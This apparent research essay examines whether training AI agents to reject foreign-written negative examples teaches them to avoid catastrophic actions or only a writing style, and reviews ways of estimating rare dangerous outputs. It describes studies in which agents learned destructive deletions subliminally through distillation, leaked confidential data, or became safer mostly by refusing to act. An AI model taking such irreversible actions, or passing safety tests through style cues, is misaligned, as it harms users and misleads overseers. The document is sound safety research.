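None of the three losses raised task success above the control's, either in the shop or on unfamiliar office tasks, and Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the learning comes from the positive examples. The effect on unconfirmed calls is less clear. DPO reduced them from 24 to 5, but it also solved far fewer tasks, and an agent that completes fewer purchases has fewer chances to make one without asking. NPO made 16 unconfirmed calls in one run and 53 in another with a different random seed, so the lower count is weak evidence of an improvement.

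The supervised stage may have left little for the negatives to correct. It had already made the bad stretches of text less likely by about 7 units of log-probability per token, a factor of roughly 1,100. On office tasks like those used in training, it had also cut unconfirmed calls from the original model's 94 to zero. An agent that fails once in a million times is in a similar position on its ordinary tasks, though it can still reach the failure by its own route.

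The negatives had side effects. One class of pairs penalised the model for completing items one at a time when a tool could handle them together. Under unlikelihood training, success at adding several products to a cart in the shop fell from 96% to 30%. So even negatives from the same source, placed at the exact step, can suppress a harmless action that resembles the penalised one.

### A habit attached to tool names

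The rise from 7 to 24 unconfirmed calls came from supervised training on examples meant to be good. In the simulated office runs among them, the agent always asked before destructive actions, but about 15,000 of the 21,000 examples came from public collections, which can't be checked for this. The count also rose for three other small models, from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the models never seeing the tools' declared effects. The models learned to ask before using some office tools with particular names, and lost part of that habit when the names changed.

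To test this, the researchers wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated runs. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, and the drop in safety violations per task wasn't statistically significant. The share of purchase tasks in which the model asked first rose from 32% to 50%. The tools may have been renamed in too few runs, or their names may be only part of the cause. Two other changes to the positives, both meant to teach the model when to decline a request, raised the number of unconfirmed calls to 42 and 64, though neither made the tool names more informative.

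This resembles the style failure because the tool's name and the irreversibility of its effect always go together in the training data, so a model can fit the examples by learning either. But a tool's name doesn't indicate who wrote the text, and the model learned the habit from positive examples. The habit also fails on unfamiliar tools, whereas an agent's own route to a catastrophe may use tools it knows well. The results therefore show that an agent can tie caution to the wrong feature, but not that it would tie caution to a writer's style.

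### Training on other models' runs

Plaut's experiment is the strongest counterexample to the idea that agents learn only style from foreign runs. Plaut drew the training pairs from the pool of 27 models. Two runs at the same task formed a pair if their safety scores differed by at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all 144 tasks, this gave 11,073 pairs with one evaluator model and 13,380 with another. Each agent trained on the pairs from 72 tasks and then attempted the other 72, where the evaluator that hadn't scored its training data scored its runs. The agents became much safer in their own runs, although they hadn't written most of the training text.

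One of the four models, Mistral NeMo 12B, had contributed no runs, and its results were similar to the others'. Pairs with foreign text on both sides can therefore change what an agent does when it generates its own text. This is consistent with the results for chat models, which were better when neither side of the pair was the model's own text.

In one example, a user asked to increase a patient's dose of the drug metformin but didn't give the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record. After training, it asked the user for the dose.

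The model that produced a run still partly predicted the run's label, since one evaluator gave the open-weight models average safety scores between 1.23 and 1.80 but gave GPT-5 2.62. An agent that learned to write more like GPT-5 might have picked up some of its caution too. The agents also became less helpful as they became safer. None of them learned to gather information and then complete the task safely, although the pool contained runs that did this. They may have learned to stop and ask in general, more than to judge which actions are dangerous.

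The agents in this study also failed often, so the training had plenty of their own bad behaviour to change. Each training configuration produced 432 test runs per agent, which is enough to measure a frequent fault but too few to measure one that occurs once in a million runs.

### The text around the action

Two studies of imitation suggest that the rest of a trajectory matters even after the harmful step is removed. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate roughly 1,000 runs in which an agent took harmful actions, such as killing another agent's process. Gemini then removed the harmful steps from a copy of the data. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each version and tested whether each resulting model would leak confidential information in a fictional scenario.

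The original model leaked in 4.6% of trials. Training on the harmful runs raised this to 24.9%, and training on the filtered ones raised it to 24.6%. Training on runs that Gemini had written as harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%, and training on harmless runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it to 11.0%. The difference between filtered and originally harmless runs must come from something in the remaining steps, but Dixit doesn't determine whether that is the wording or the order and choice of tool calls. The leaking test used a single prompt, so the exact rates may not hold for other prompts.

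Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, separated style from behaviour more carefully. They trained a teacher model to prefer deletion, had it write plans for harmless tasks, and discarded every plan that contained a deletion tool or a word such as "remove" or "clean". They then trained a student model of the same 8-billion-parameter type on the remaining plans. In a simulated environment where tool calls took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the model without this training.

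The teacher's plans always opened with a command and were between about a seventh and a fifth as long as the base model's, depending on the training seed. A simple classifier that only counted words separated the two sets perfectly. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one. Its plans had the same clipped style, yet only 11.2% of its student's runs ended in destruction. That student's first substantive action was destructive in 4.9% of runs, against 24.9% for the deletion-biased teacher's student and 3.2% for the untrained model. So a classifier can identify perfectly which model wrote a plan from its style, even if the style isn't what passes on the dangerous behaviour. It is not known what does, and the effect varied a great deal between training seeds.

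Style mattered more when the agent had to commit to a plan in a single turn. Even when the teacher had been trained on random harmless tasks, its student chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of cases, up from 1.2%, because the short plans had taught it to act at once. An engineer's blunt negative examples also combine clipped sentences with no checking, so training against them might help by making an agent check more often. It would help less with the polite deletion in the disk-cleaning example, where the agent does check but misreads what it finds.

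Both studies trained models to make the trajectories more likely, whereas training on negatives makes them less likely. To first order, the effects of both depend on the same overlap between gradients, so a negative's surrounding text may also teach the agent something unintended. This could be useful if the text reflects a reckless disposition, or harmful if it consists of sensible steps that the agent needs elsewhere.

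### The missing experiment

Several recent methods for agent safety avoid foreign text in one way or another, but none of them tests what foreign negatives do:

- *AgentBoundary* (2026) trains a model to correct an agent's unsafe thoughts with as few changes as possible.
- *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) has the agent's own base model write the safe actions, so that they stay close to its natural output.
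- *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from the agent's own failed runs and generates corrected versions, which requires failures that are frequent enough to collect.

A direct test has to measure the agent's own route to the harmful action, which is nearly impossible when the action is truly rare. Researchers could instead choose a harmful action that the agent takes in, say, 2% of sandbox runs and treat it as if it were rare. They would collect a few hundred of these runs and keep most of them out of training. Plaut's set-up could supply suitable agents, since their unsafe runs are common. Fine-tuning an agent to delete things, as Dang and colleagues did, would give more control over the rate, but the route might be less natural.

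Each copy of the agent would then train on different pairs, with the same tasks and number of steps. The last two columns give the deletion rates that the two-feature example predicts for the agent's own runs, first when style differs more than the action (3 against 1) and then when the action differs more.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Style larger | Action larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | Own voice, safe | None | 2% | 2% |
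| Foreign negatives | Own voice, safe | Foreign, dangerous | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Style contrast only | Own voice, safe | Foreign, safe | 2% | 2% |
| Both sides foreign | Foreign, safe | Foreign, dangerous | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Both sides own | Own voice, safe | Own voice, dangerous | 0.14% | 0.02% |

The numbers are illustrative. If foreign negatives barely outperform positives alone while the agent's own negatives work well, the model has learned to reject the foreign style instead of the catastrophic action. If both kinds of negative work about equally well, developers have much less to worry about. Training on the style contrast alone shows how much of any change comes from rejecting the engineer's style. A rate above 2% after this training would mean that rejecting the style makes the agent's own route more likely. The positives-only copy is needed because positives may reduce the rate by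 themselves, as they did in EffectWorld.

The main measure should be the number of deletions when the agent works freely on new tasks. A good fit to the pairs isn't enough, since *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* warns that DPO can fit its pairs perfectly and leave a chat model's free output unchanged. The four-cell test on the reserved runs would show which probabilities had changed. The researchers should also record how many tasks the agent completes, because an agent that stops using its tools would also delete nothing.

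Distinguishing 1.2% from 2% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 4,000 runs per version. Several training seeds are also necessary, because three students of the same kind in Dang and colleagues' single-turn test chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases.

Two variations on the experiment would help apply the result to rare catastrophes. The first would take foreign negatives from several sources, such as an engineer, a closely related model and an incident log, because the effect may depend on how unusual the text looks to the agent. The second would use agents that initially take the action in 10%, 2% and 0.5% of runs. If foreign negatives become less effective relative to the agent's own as the action becomes rarer, the results at 2% would understate the problem for an action that occurs once in a million runs.

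## How can one check which lesson a model has learned?

The most direct check is to compare how training changed the probabilities of safe and dangerous actions, each written both in the agent's own voice and in a foreign style. This takes some work because the agent almost never writes the dangerous action in its own voice. Easier checks on the training data can show before training whether style predicts the labels, but not whether the model will rely on style.

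The table lists the checks roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. The last column shows which checks researchers have used and which are proposals based on reasoning about the loss.

| Check | When | What it takes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths and formats | Before training | The data | Published, for chat models |
| Source classifier | Before training | The data | Published for chat models, with the whole response visible; hiding the dangerous call is a proposal |
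| Log-probability per token | Before training | One pass of the policy over each text | A published measurement; screening negatives with it is a proposal |
| Speed at which the loss falls | During training | Nothing extra | Published, for chat models |
| Share of the margin outside the dangerous call | During training | A log of each token's probability | Proposal |
| Four-cell test | After training | Texts of all four kinds | Proposal |
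| Probability at the decision point | After training | Sandbox runs | Published in a similar form for chat models; a proposal for tool calls |
| Rare-output estimation | After training | Many samples, sometimes a second model | Published, for small models and chat models |

### Before training

A developer can start with simple counts that compare the chosen and rejected responses. Curci and colleagues recorded how often the chosen response was longer, and by how much. In the data with many writers and a judge, it was longer in 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. In the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the median difference was 510 characters. For agents, a developer would also compare the number of steps, the format of the tool calls and how often the agent checks something before acting. The comparison should use the raw text the model receives, since a transcript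 viewer can hide tags.

A *source classifier* combines many such features. It is a simple model, such as a logistic regression, that tries to tell positives from negatives without access to the dangerous action. One way to build it is as follows:

1. In every run, positive or negative, replace the decisive tool call with the same placeholder. A placeholder in the negatives alone would reveal the label.
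2. Remove the sentence that announces the action and everything after the call, such as "Done. Space freed."
3. Fit one classifier on formatting features and another on word counts.
4. Test both on tasks that were not used for fitting. Curci and colleagues kept all responses to the same prompt together when they split their data, so that the classifier couldn't profit from having met the prompt before.
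5. Repeat the test within each type of task, because a cue can point in opposite directions in different types and cancel out overall.

If the classifier does well, it may be detecting conduct as well as style. For instance, the engineer's negatives skip the check beforehand, which an agent should learn not to do. To isolate style, the engineer can also write some safe runs, and the developer can fit a second classifier to tell them from the agent's safe runs. Since both groups are safe, a second classifier that does well must be relying on something other than danger.

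Curci and colleagues considered a similar objection, that some tasks require certain formatting marks in the answer. They replied that a mark the task requires should appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, so it couldn't predict the label. This reasoning doesn't apply to caution in agents, which should differ between positive and negative examples.

High accuracy from the source classifier shows that a shortcut is available, but the model may not use it. Dang and colleagues could identify the author of an agent's plans perfectly by counting words, yet the style of the plans accounted for little of the destructive behaviour that their student models picked up. Chance accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either. With 400 test pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the classifier can miss a weak cue. It may also rely on the wrong features. Perplexity without the prompt,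 for instance, missed a difference that Ardoin and colleagues' classifier found in the model's activations. Fitting the source classifier to the policy's own activations would therefore be a more demanding check, because they are closer to what training can use.

A well-known precedent comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the SNLI data set, paid workers read a caption and wrote one sentence of each kind, so the examples were written for the purpose, like an engineer's negatives. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the captions. The classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Contradictions, for example, often contained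 words such as "nobody" and "never". Published models that used both sentences did much worse on the test examples this classifier got wrong than on the full test set.

Researchers then found shortcuts that such a classifier can't detect. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, showed that models tended to accept that one sentence followed from another if all its words appeared in the other. Detecting that cue requires both sentences. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built artificial datasets to show that a trivial pattern can determine every label even when a classifier given only part of the input does no better than chance. The same could happen with agents if an engineer tends to repeat the user's wording. A classifier given only the agent's text would miss this pattern, but the policy could learn it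 because it also receives the request.

The last check before training uses the policy itself. For each text, the developer computes the average log-probability per token,

$$\bar\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $T$ contains the tokens of the agent's turns outside the dangerous call. Suppose the average is −0.4 for the agent's own runs and −2.6 for the engineer's negatives, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 67% and 7%. If the engineer's safe runs average −2.5, nearly all of the gap is due to style. If they average −0.6, the policy mainly finds the reckless conduct surprising.

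Two texts with the same average predictability can still differ in voice, since G. found that a model can classify text as not its own even when it predicts that text easily. A negative example borrowed from another model can also be *more* predictable than the agent's own runs if the other model writes blander prose, and this difference reveals the source just as well.

### During training

A loss that collapses within a few steps, as with the GPT-4o pairs in Wang and colleagues' comparison of safety data, is a warning sign. But a model that already represents irreversible harm strongly might also fit its pairs quickly for the right reason. A short control run could help distinguish these cases, with the agent's safe runs as chosen examples and the engineer's safe runs as rejected ones. If the loss falls just as fast on these pairs, style alone can explain the speed.

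The developer can also find out which tokens account for the DPO margin. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model. The margin is then an exact sum over tokens:

$$m=\beta\left[\sum_{t\in y^+}\delta_t-\sum_{t\in y^-}\delta_t\right]$$

Suppose the margin is 5 with $\beta=0.1$, the chosen text has gained 4, and the rejected text has lost 46, of which only 3 come from the deletion command. Tokens outside that command then account for 47 of the total change of 50, or 94% of the margin.

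That number needs careful interpretation. An agent may decide on the deletion a sentence or two before the command, so it helps to divide the remaining tokens into formatting, reasoning and the announcement of the action. The share should also be compared with the call's length. If the call makes up 2% of the tokens, a 6% share is more than its length would suggest. Even a large share for the call doesn't prove that the lesson will carry over, because training lowered the command's probability in the context of the engineer's text. The breakdown is most useful for catching obvious failures, such as the closing-tag problem it could have exposed in Kovalenko and Redchych's early runs, where the overall loss on the negatives looked fine.

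### The four-cell test

The *four-cell test* measures how training changed the probability of each combination of voice and action. For each new task, the developer needs a safe and a dangerous text in the agent's own voice and another such pair in the foreign style. The texts in each pair should be identical up to the decisive step. The developer computes each text's log-probability under the policy before and after training and takes the difference. Ren and Sutherland similarly tracked rewordings of chosen and rejected responses during DPO, but they didn't vary voice and danger independently.

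These are invented average changes for two agents:

| | Foreign, dangerous | Foreign, safe | Own voice, dangerous | Own voice, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −12 | −11 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Agent B | −9 | −1 | −7 | +0.1 |

For agent A, the average effect of style is the mean change for foreign text minus the mean change for own-voice text:

$$\frac{-12-11}{2}-\frac{-0.4-0.1}{2}=-11.25$$

The average effect of the action is the mean change for dangerous text minus the mean change for safe text:

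$$\frac{-12-0.4}{2}-\frac{-11-0.1}{2}=-0.65$$

Agent A has mostly learned to avoid the foreign style. The engineer's dangerous text is now about 160,000 times less likely ($e^{12}\approx163{,}000$), but the agent's own route is only about 1.5 times less likely ($e^{0.4}\approx1.5$). If the agent used to delete one database a day, it would now delete about two every three days. For agent B, the style effect is −1.55 and the action effect is −7.55. Its own route is now about 1,100 times less likely, while its safe behaviour has hardly changed.

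The averages alone can make the training look more effective than it was. Agent A's action effect of −0.65 averages a difference of −1 in the foreign style and only −0.3 in its own voice, which is the voice it uses when it acts. A developer should therefore report all four numbers.

Averaging the change in log-probability over routes can also overstate the reduction in risk. Suppose there are ten equally likely routes to the deletion, and training lowers the log-probability of nine by 10 units and leaves the tenth unchanged. The deletion becomes only about ten times rarer, because the unchanged route still carries a tenth of the original risk, but the mean change of −9 would imply that it is some 8,000 times rarer. The developer can avoid this error by adding up the routes' probabilities before and after training and comparing the two totals.

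### Measuring at the decision point

Dangerous actions in the agent's own voice are the hardest examples to obtain. Complete examples are too rare to collect, but the agent's ordinary runs often reach a point where it could delete something next. A developer can take such a run from a sandbox, stop it just before the tool call and compute the probability that the policy would make the dangerous call. The developer doesn't need to execute the call, and the agent itself has written everything up to that point.

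The calculation has to include the different ways of writing the call. If $h$ is the run so far and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of calls that would destroy the data, the quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{danger}\mid h)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\pi_\theta(c\mid h).$$

Suppose that training lowers the probability of `rm -rf /srv/db` from 2% to 0.01% but raises that of the equivalent `find /srv/db -delete` from 0.1% to 1.5%. The first command has become 200 times rarer, but their combined probability has fallen only from 2.1% to about 1.5%. If there are too many variants to list, the developer can sample a few thousand short continuations and use a program to classify the calls. If the agent reasons before it acts, it should write fresh reasoning in each sample, because the probability of the call depends on that reasoning.

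Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar measurement on chat models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For questions about making dangerous substances, they fixed an answer in advance and computed the probability of its most informative word, given the question and the words before it. This takes a single pass through the model, but it gives higher probabilities than scoring the whole answer, and it applies directly only if an attacker can supply the beginning of the answer.

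Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show how to get from single points to a whole run. They wanted to know how often a given token would appear in a model's output. In each ordinary run, they added up the token's probability at every step until it appeared, if it ever did. The average of these sums over many runs is the probability they were looking for, so even runs without the token contribute to the estimate. For an agent, the corresponding formula would be

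$$\mu=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k P(\text{danger at step }k\mid h_k)\right],$$

with the sum ending at the first dangerous call.

A low probability at one decision point is weak evidence about the others. Suppose an agent can reach the database deletion by two routes. In nearly every run, it recognises the live database and deletes it with a probability of one in a billion. In one run in 100,000, it mistakes the database for an old copy and deletes it with a probability of 10%. The second route contributes $10^{-5}\times0.1=10^{-6}$, which is almost all of the risk. A developer who examines 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of never seeing the second route, and in that case would estimate the risk at about one in a billion, a thousand times too low.

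The developer can make the mistake more common by changing the sandbox instead of writing the mistake into the agent's turn. For example, a README that describes a finished migration, next to files with old dates, may lead the agent to the wrong conclusion in its own words. The developer can then estimate how likely the agent is to carry out the deletion once it is mistaken. The overall risk also depends on how often real servers look like this.

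Small differences in context can greatly change a model's behavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request, the chat model Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst rewording it was 19%. A test with only one version of the disk-cleaning request could be equally unrepresentative.

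### What methods for estimating rare outputs add

The ideal measurement would cover all routes at once, but plain sampling can't provide it. Even if 100,000 runs produce no deletions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

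*Importance sampling* gets around this by sampling from a second model, $q$, that produces the event more often, and then correcting for the difference. With $D(y)=1$ for a run that contains the catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,D(y_i).$$

Angell and colleagues made $q$ by adding a direction associated with harmful answers to a chat model's activations. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single answers by models that don't reason before answering.

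Yang and colleagues instead train $q$ by adjusting the original model's weights until the event becomes common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. One of their motivating examples is an agent that deletes a production database, but their tests measure which words appear in outputs of up to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For events in GPT-2 with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, once $q$ was trained, 128 samples gave an estimate within about a factor of 15 of the true value in 95% of attempts.

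Yang and colleagues also describe an error that closely resembles the style failure. If $q$ reaches the event through text that is unnatural for the original model, it rarely samples the routes that the original model would take, and most estimates are too low. A developer who made $q$ by fine-tuning the agent on an engineer's blunt deletions could easily make this error, because the samples would be full of deletions like the engineer's rather than the agent's own.

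Long runs are also a problem because the correction multiplies together one ratio for each token the agent writes. A consistent 1% difference per token grows to a factor of about nine trillion over 3,000 tokens, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare outputs without a second model. The method keeps a fixed number of partly written outputs and regularly sorts them into groups, using the model's activations early on and a harm score later. It copies outputs in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, but bad groups make it noisy. For a toxic story ending with a probability of about $1.2\times10^{-5}$,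 the best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but grouping by the harm score alone was less efficient than plain sampling.

Agent developers can reuse the samples if they later discover another kind of dangerous call. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling, most versions of their method still gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Two methods with a specially adapted $q$ gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original definition. These tests covered stories and single chat answers, not tool calls.

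Estimators also differ in the direction of their errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared four methods on tiny models with one to four layers. Two methods searched for inputs that produce the event, but for the rarest events they often found none and returned zero. A third, which recombined activations, tended to overestimate. The fourth, introduced in the paper, was less biased but varied more from event to event. For a catastrophic action, an estimate that is ten times too high is usually less dangerous than an estimate of zero, so a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice even if it is less accurate.

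Jones and colleagues address a different gap, between the few hundred tasks in a test and the many more a model meets after release. They calculate the probability of the bad behaviour for each test query, then use the ten highest values to extrapolate how the worst case grows with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case of misuse among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. For an agent, it would also depend on good estimates for the individual tasks, so if those estimates missed a way of reaching the bad behaviour, the forecast would miss it too.

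### Results that look better than they are

The easiest mistake is to test on negatives held back from the engineer's set. These contain new tasks in the same style, so agent A would pass with a change of about −12. Testing on negatives written by a second engineer is stricter, and a poor result would show that the lesson was narrow. A good result would still be inconclusive, because the agent may have learned to reject several foreign styles, or anything it finds surprising.

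Tests that insert text in the agent's turn have a similar weakness. A common kind gives the agent a record of misconduct it didn't write and measures whether it continues the misconduct. An agent that has learned to reject foreign text may stop because the text is foreign, and the developer would count this as safe behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' study of inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned most such records, though possibly because of their content. Warning models that their turns might contain inserted text made them depart from it more often, but also made them flag more of their own text by mistake.

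A control with harmless foreign text would help. If the agent also stops an engineer's safe clean-up, its refusal to continue the dangerous one is weak evidence of what it has learned about danger. Wang and colleagues recommend making inserted text more realistic in high-stakes tests, and reporting separately whether a model notices the insertion and whether it changes course.

Finally, an agent may cause less damage because it does less of everything, as may have happened after DPO in Kovalenko and Redchych's shop. In the four-cell test, this lowers the probability of safe calls as well. If the changes in the agent's own voice are −0.9 for dangerous calls and −0.8 for safe ones, the deletion is about 2.5 times rarer than before, but only 1.1 times rarer relative to safe calls. The risk could then return once further training makes the agent active again.

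Counting dangerous calls per opportunity instead of per run removes part of this effect. The developer should also check that the agent's tool calls still work. If a deletion command fails because it is missing a closing tag, the agent hasn't learned to leave the database alone.

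## Does rewriting bad examples in the model's own voice work?

Rewriting examples in the model's own voice has improved training when the examples were good ones, mostly solutions to mathematics problems. No published study appears to have rewritten examples of catastrophic actions in an agent's voice, trained the agent to reject them, and measured how often it still took those actions. The case for rewriting bad examples rests on the mathematics of the training loss, results with good examples, and a few experiments with milder kinds of bad text.

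### The method on the database example

The aim is to turn the engineer's blunt deletion of `/srv/db` into text that the agent might have written, while keeping the deletion itself:

1. Put the deletion command into the agent's usual tool-call format and fix it, including its arguments. The policy may rewrite everything before the command but not the command.
2. Show the policy the employee's request and the engineer's run, and tell it to retell the run as it would have done the task, ending with the fixed call.
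3. Let the policy carry out the earlier steps in a sandbox copy of the server. The engineer's run contains no directory check, so if the policy adds one, it needs a real result to respond to.
4. Remove the instruction and the engineer's run from the context, so that the retelling directly follows the employee's request.
5. Replay the retelling in a fresh sandbox and have a program confirm that no copy of the data survives. This catches retellings that make a backup first or delete a different directory.
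6. Compute the retelling's average log-probability per token, leaving out the fixed call, and compare it with that of the agent's normal runs.

The earlier averages were −0.4 for the agent's normal runs and −2.6 for the engineer's. If nearly all the normal runs fall between −0.6 and −0.25, a retelling at −0.5 passes, while one at −1.5 is still foreign. One at −0.1 should also fail, because it is unusually predictable.

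A retelling can pass all these checks without following the agent's own route:

> The disk is full, and `/srv/db` is by far the largest directory on it. I'll delete it to free up the space.

Rewriting makes the sentences sound like the agent, but the actions are still the ones the engineer chose. The agent would normally check the directory first, and would delete it only if it mistook the live database for an old copy. The engineer's run contains nothing that would cause that mistake. To fix this, the developer can ask the policy to include a reason that would have convinced it, or put a misleading README in the sandbox.

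The constructed two-feature example gives an idea of how thorough the rewriting has to be. Let $g$ be the difference in style between positives and negatives, where the difference in action is 1. Training to a margin of 5 then makes the agent's own deletion less likely by a factor of

$$e^{5/(1+g^2)}.$$

With the original gap of 3, the factor is 1.65. Removing a tenth of the gap raises the factor to 1.8, so a rewrite that removes only a small part of the gap would achieve very little. Removing two thirds of the gap raises the factor to 12, and removing the whole gap raises it to 148.

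### Retelling solutions to mathematics problems

Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of good examples. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied a method called digest-and-retell to about 48,000 expert solutions to math problems. The model first tries each problem ten times without help, and if any answer is correct, one of its correct solutions replaces the expert's. If all ten attempts fail, the model sees the expert's solution and tries ten more times to solve the problem in its own way. If those fail too, the expert's solution stays in the data.

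The table shows how often each level applied, and the average log-probability that the model gave to whole solutions before training.

| | Share of problems | Expert's solution | Model's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: solved unaided | 60% | −184 | −83 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: retold | 24% | −281 | −259 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: expert's solution kept | 16% | −296 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: solved unaided | 56% | −193 | −128 |
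| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: retold | 34% | −342 | −303 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: expert's solution kept | 10% | −388 | – |

Both models scored higher after training on the mixture than after training on the experts' solutions. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen averaged 21.7% before training, 23.2% after training on the experts' solutions and 30.3% after training on the mixture. Llama's averages were 15.4%, 11.4% and 19.1%. Zhao and colleagues also used dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. With this method, the mixture raised Qwen's average from 36.6% to 42.0% and Llama's from 22.5% to 24.1%.

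The first level is almost useless for catastrophic negatives because it depends on the agent producing the example unaided. Nearly all of them would have to come from retelling. In the table, the solutions Qwen produced by itself were much more probable than the expert's, but retelling raised the log-probability by only about 8%, and by 11% for Llama. These figures don't show how foreign the retellings still were, because the retold problems were harder and totals for whole solutions depend on length.

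Retelling still helped somewhat on its own. When Zhao and colleagues replaced only the solutions that Qwen had retold, its average under dynamic fine-tuning rose from 36.6% to 38.4%. Replacing only those it had solved unaided gave 38.8%, and replacing both sets gave 42.0%.

### Training a model to rewrite

Retelling may have a weak effect partly because the model writes the text with the expert's solution and an instruction in its context, while training scores the text with only the problem in context. Text that is natural in the first context may be unnatural in the second. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate rewriter. They froze the original model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, to produce the rewrites.

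For each problem, the rewriter produced ten candidates $\tilde y$, and each earned the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{task}}\,(\lambda_{\text{dist}}\,r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\,r_{\text{div}}).$$

The first term, $r_{\text{task}}$, is 1 if the final answer is correct and a judge model finds the reasoning valid, and 0 otherwise, so a wrong rewrite gets no reward even if it sounds natural. The term $r_{\text{dist}}$ rewards a high average log-probability per token under the frozen model, computed without the expert's solution or the rewriting instruction. The term $r_{\text{div}}$ rewards candidates that differ in meaning from the other correct ones. The two $\lambda$s set the weights.

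In one example, the problem was to find the largest three-digit number in base 8 that is divisible by 7. The expert's solution had a loss of 0.74 per token, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary rewrite by the model and 0.44 for the trained rewriter's version. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 48%, 53% and 64%. The trained rewriter's version split the solution into six titled steps, beginning with one for understanding the problem. This wasn't more elegant, but it was evidently how the model tended to write.

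Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 50,000 examples prepared in different ways. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 18.9% on mathematics and 45.2% on general questions before fine-tuning. The last column shows how many rewrites passed the check for correct answers and reasoning.

| Training data | Mathematics | General questions | Rewrites that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
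| Experts' solutions | 21.8% | 37.3% | – |
| One fixed rewriting prompt | 19.8% | 40.3% | 66% |
| Digest-and-retell | 20.3% | 40.4% | 67% |
| Trained rewriter | 21.1% | 43.2% | 75% |
| Trained rewriter, rewarded only for correctness | 20.1% | 39.2% | 78% |

The trained rewriter kept most of the benefit for mathematics and caused much less forgetting. It also did better than digest-and-retell on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The last row is the most relevant to negatives, because the rewriter rewarded only for correctness passed the check most often, yet its rewrites were the least useful of the four kinds for training. By analogy, a developer who confirms that the rewrite kept the deletion still doesn't know whether the rest of the text is in the agent's voice. Checking the voice requires the separate comparison of probabilities in step 6.

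Training the rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, compared with 1.5 for producing the rewrites and 5.8 for fine-tuning the model on them. A developer might need to train the rewriter only once. When Wang and colleagues applied the mathematics rewriter to logic problems, 68% of its rewrites passed, compared with 70% for one trained on logic. For medical questions, the figures were 70% and 71%. If this held for agents, a developer could train the rewriter on foreign runs of harmless tasks, which are easy to collect and check, then use it on the few dangerous ones. But going from safe to catastrophic runs is a bigger change than going from mathematics to medicine, and all the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

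### A failure caused by drifting meaning

In *SuperRL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to use expert solutions in reinforcement learning, where a model normally learns only from answers it has just generated. Adding the solutions directly made performance worse, so they had the current policy rewrite each one first. The rewrites were closer to the policy's own distribution but brought no gain.

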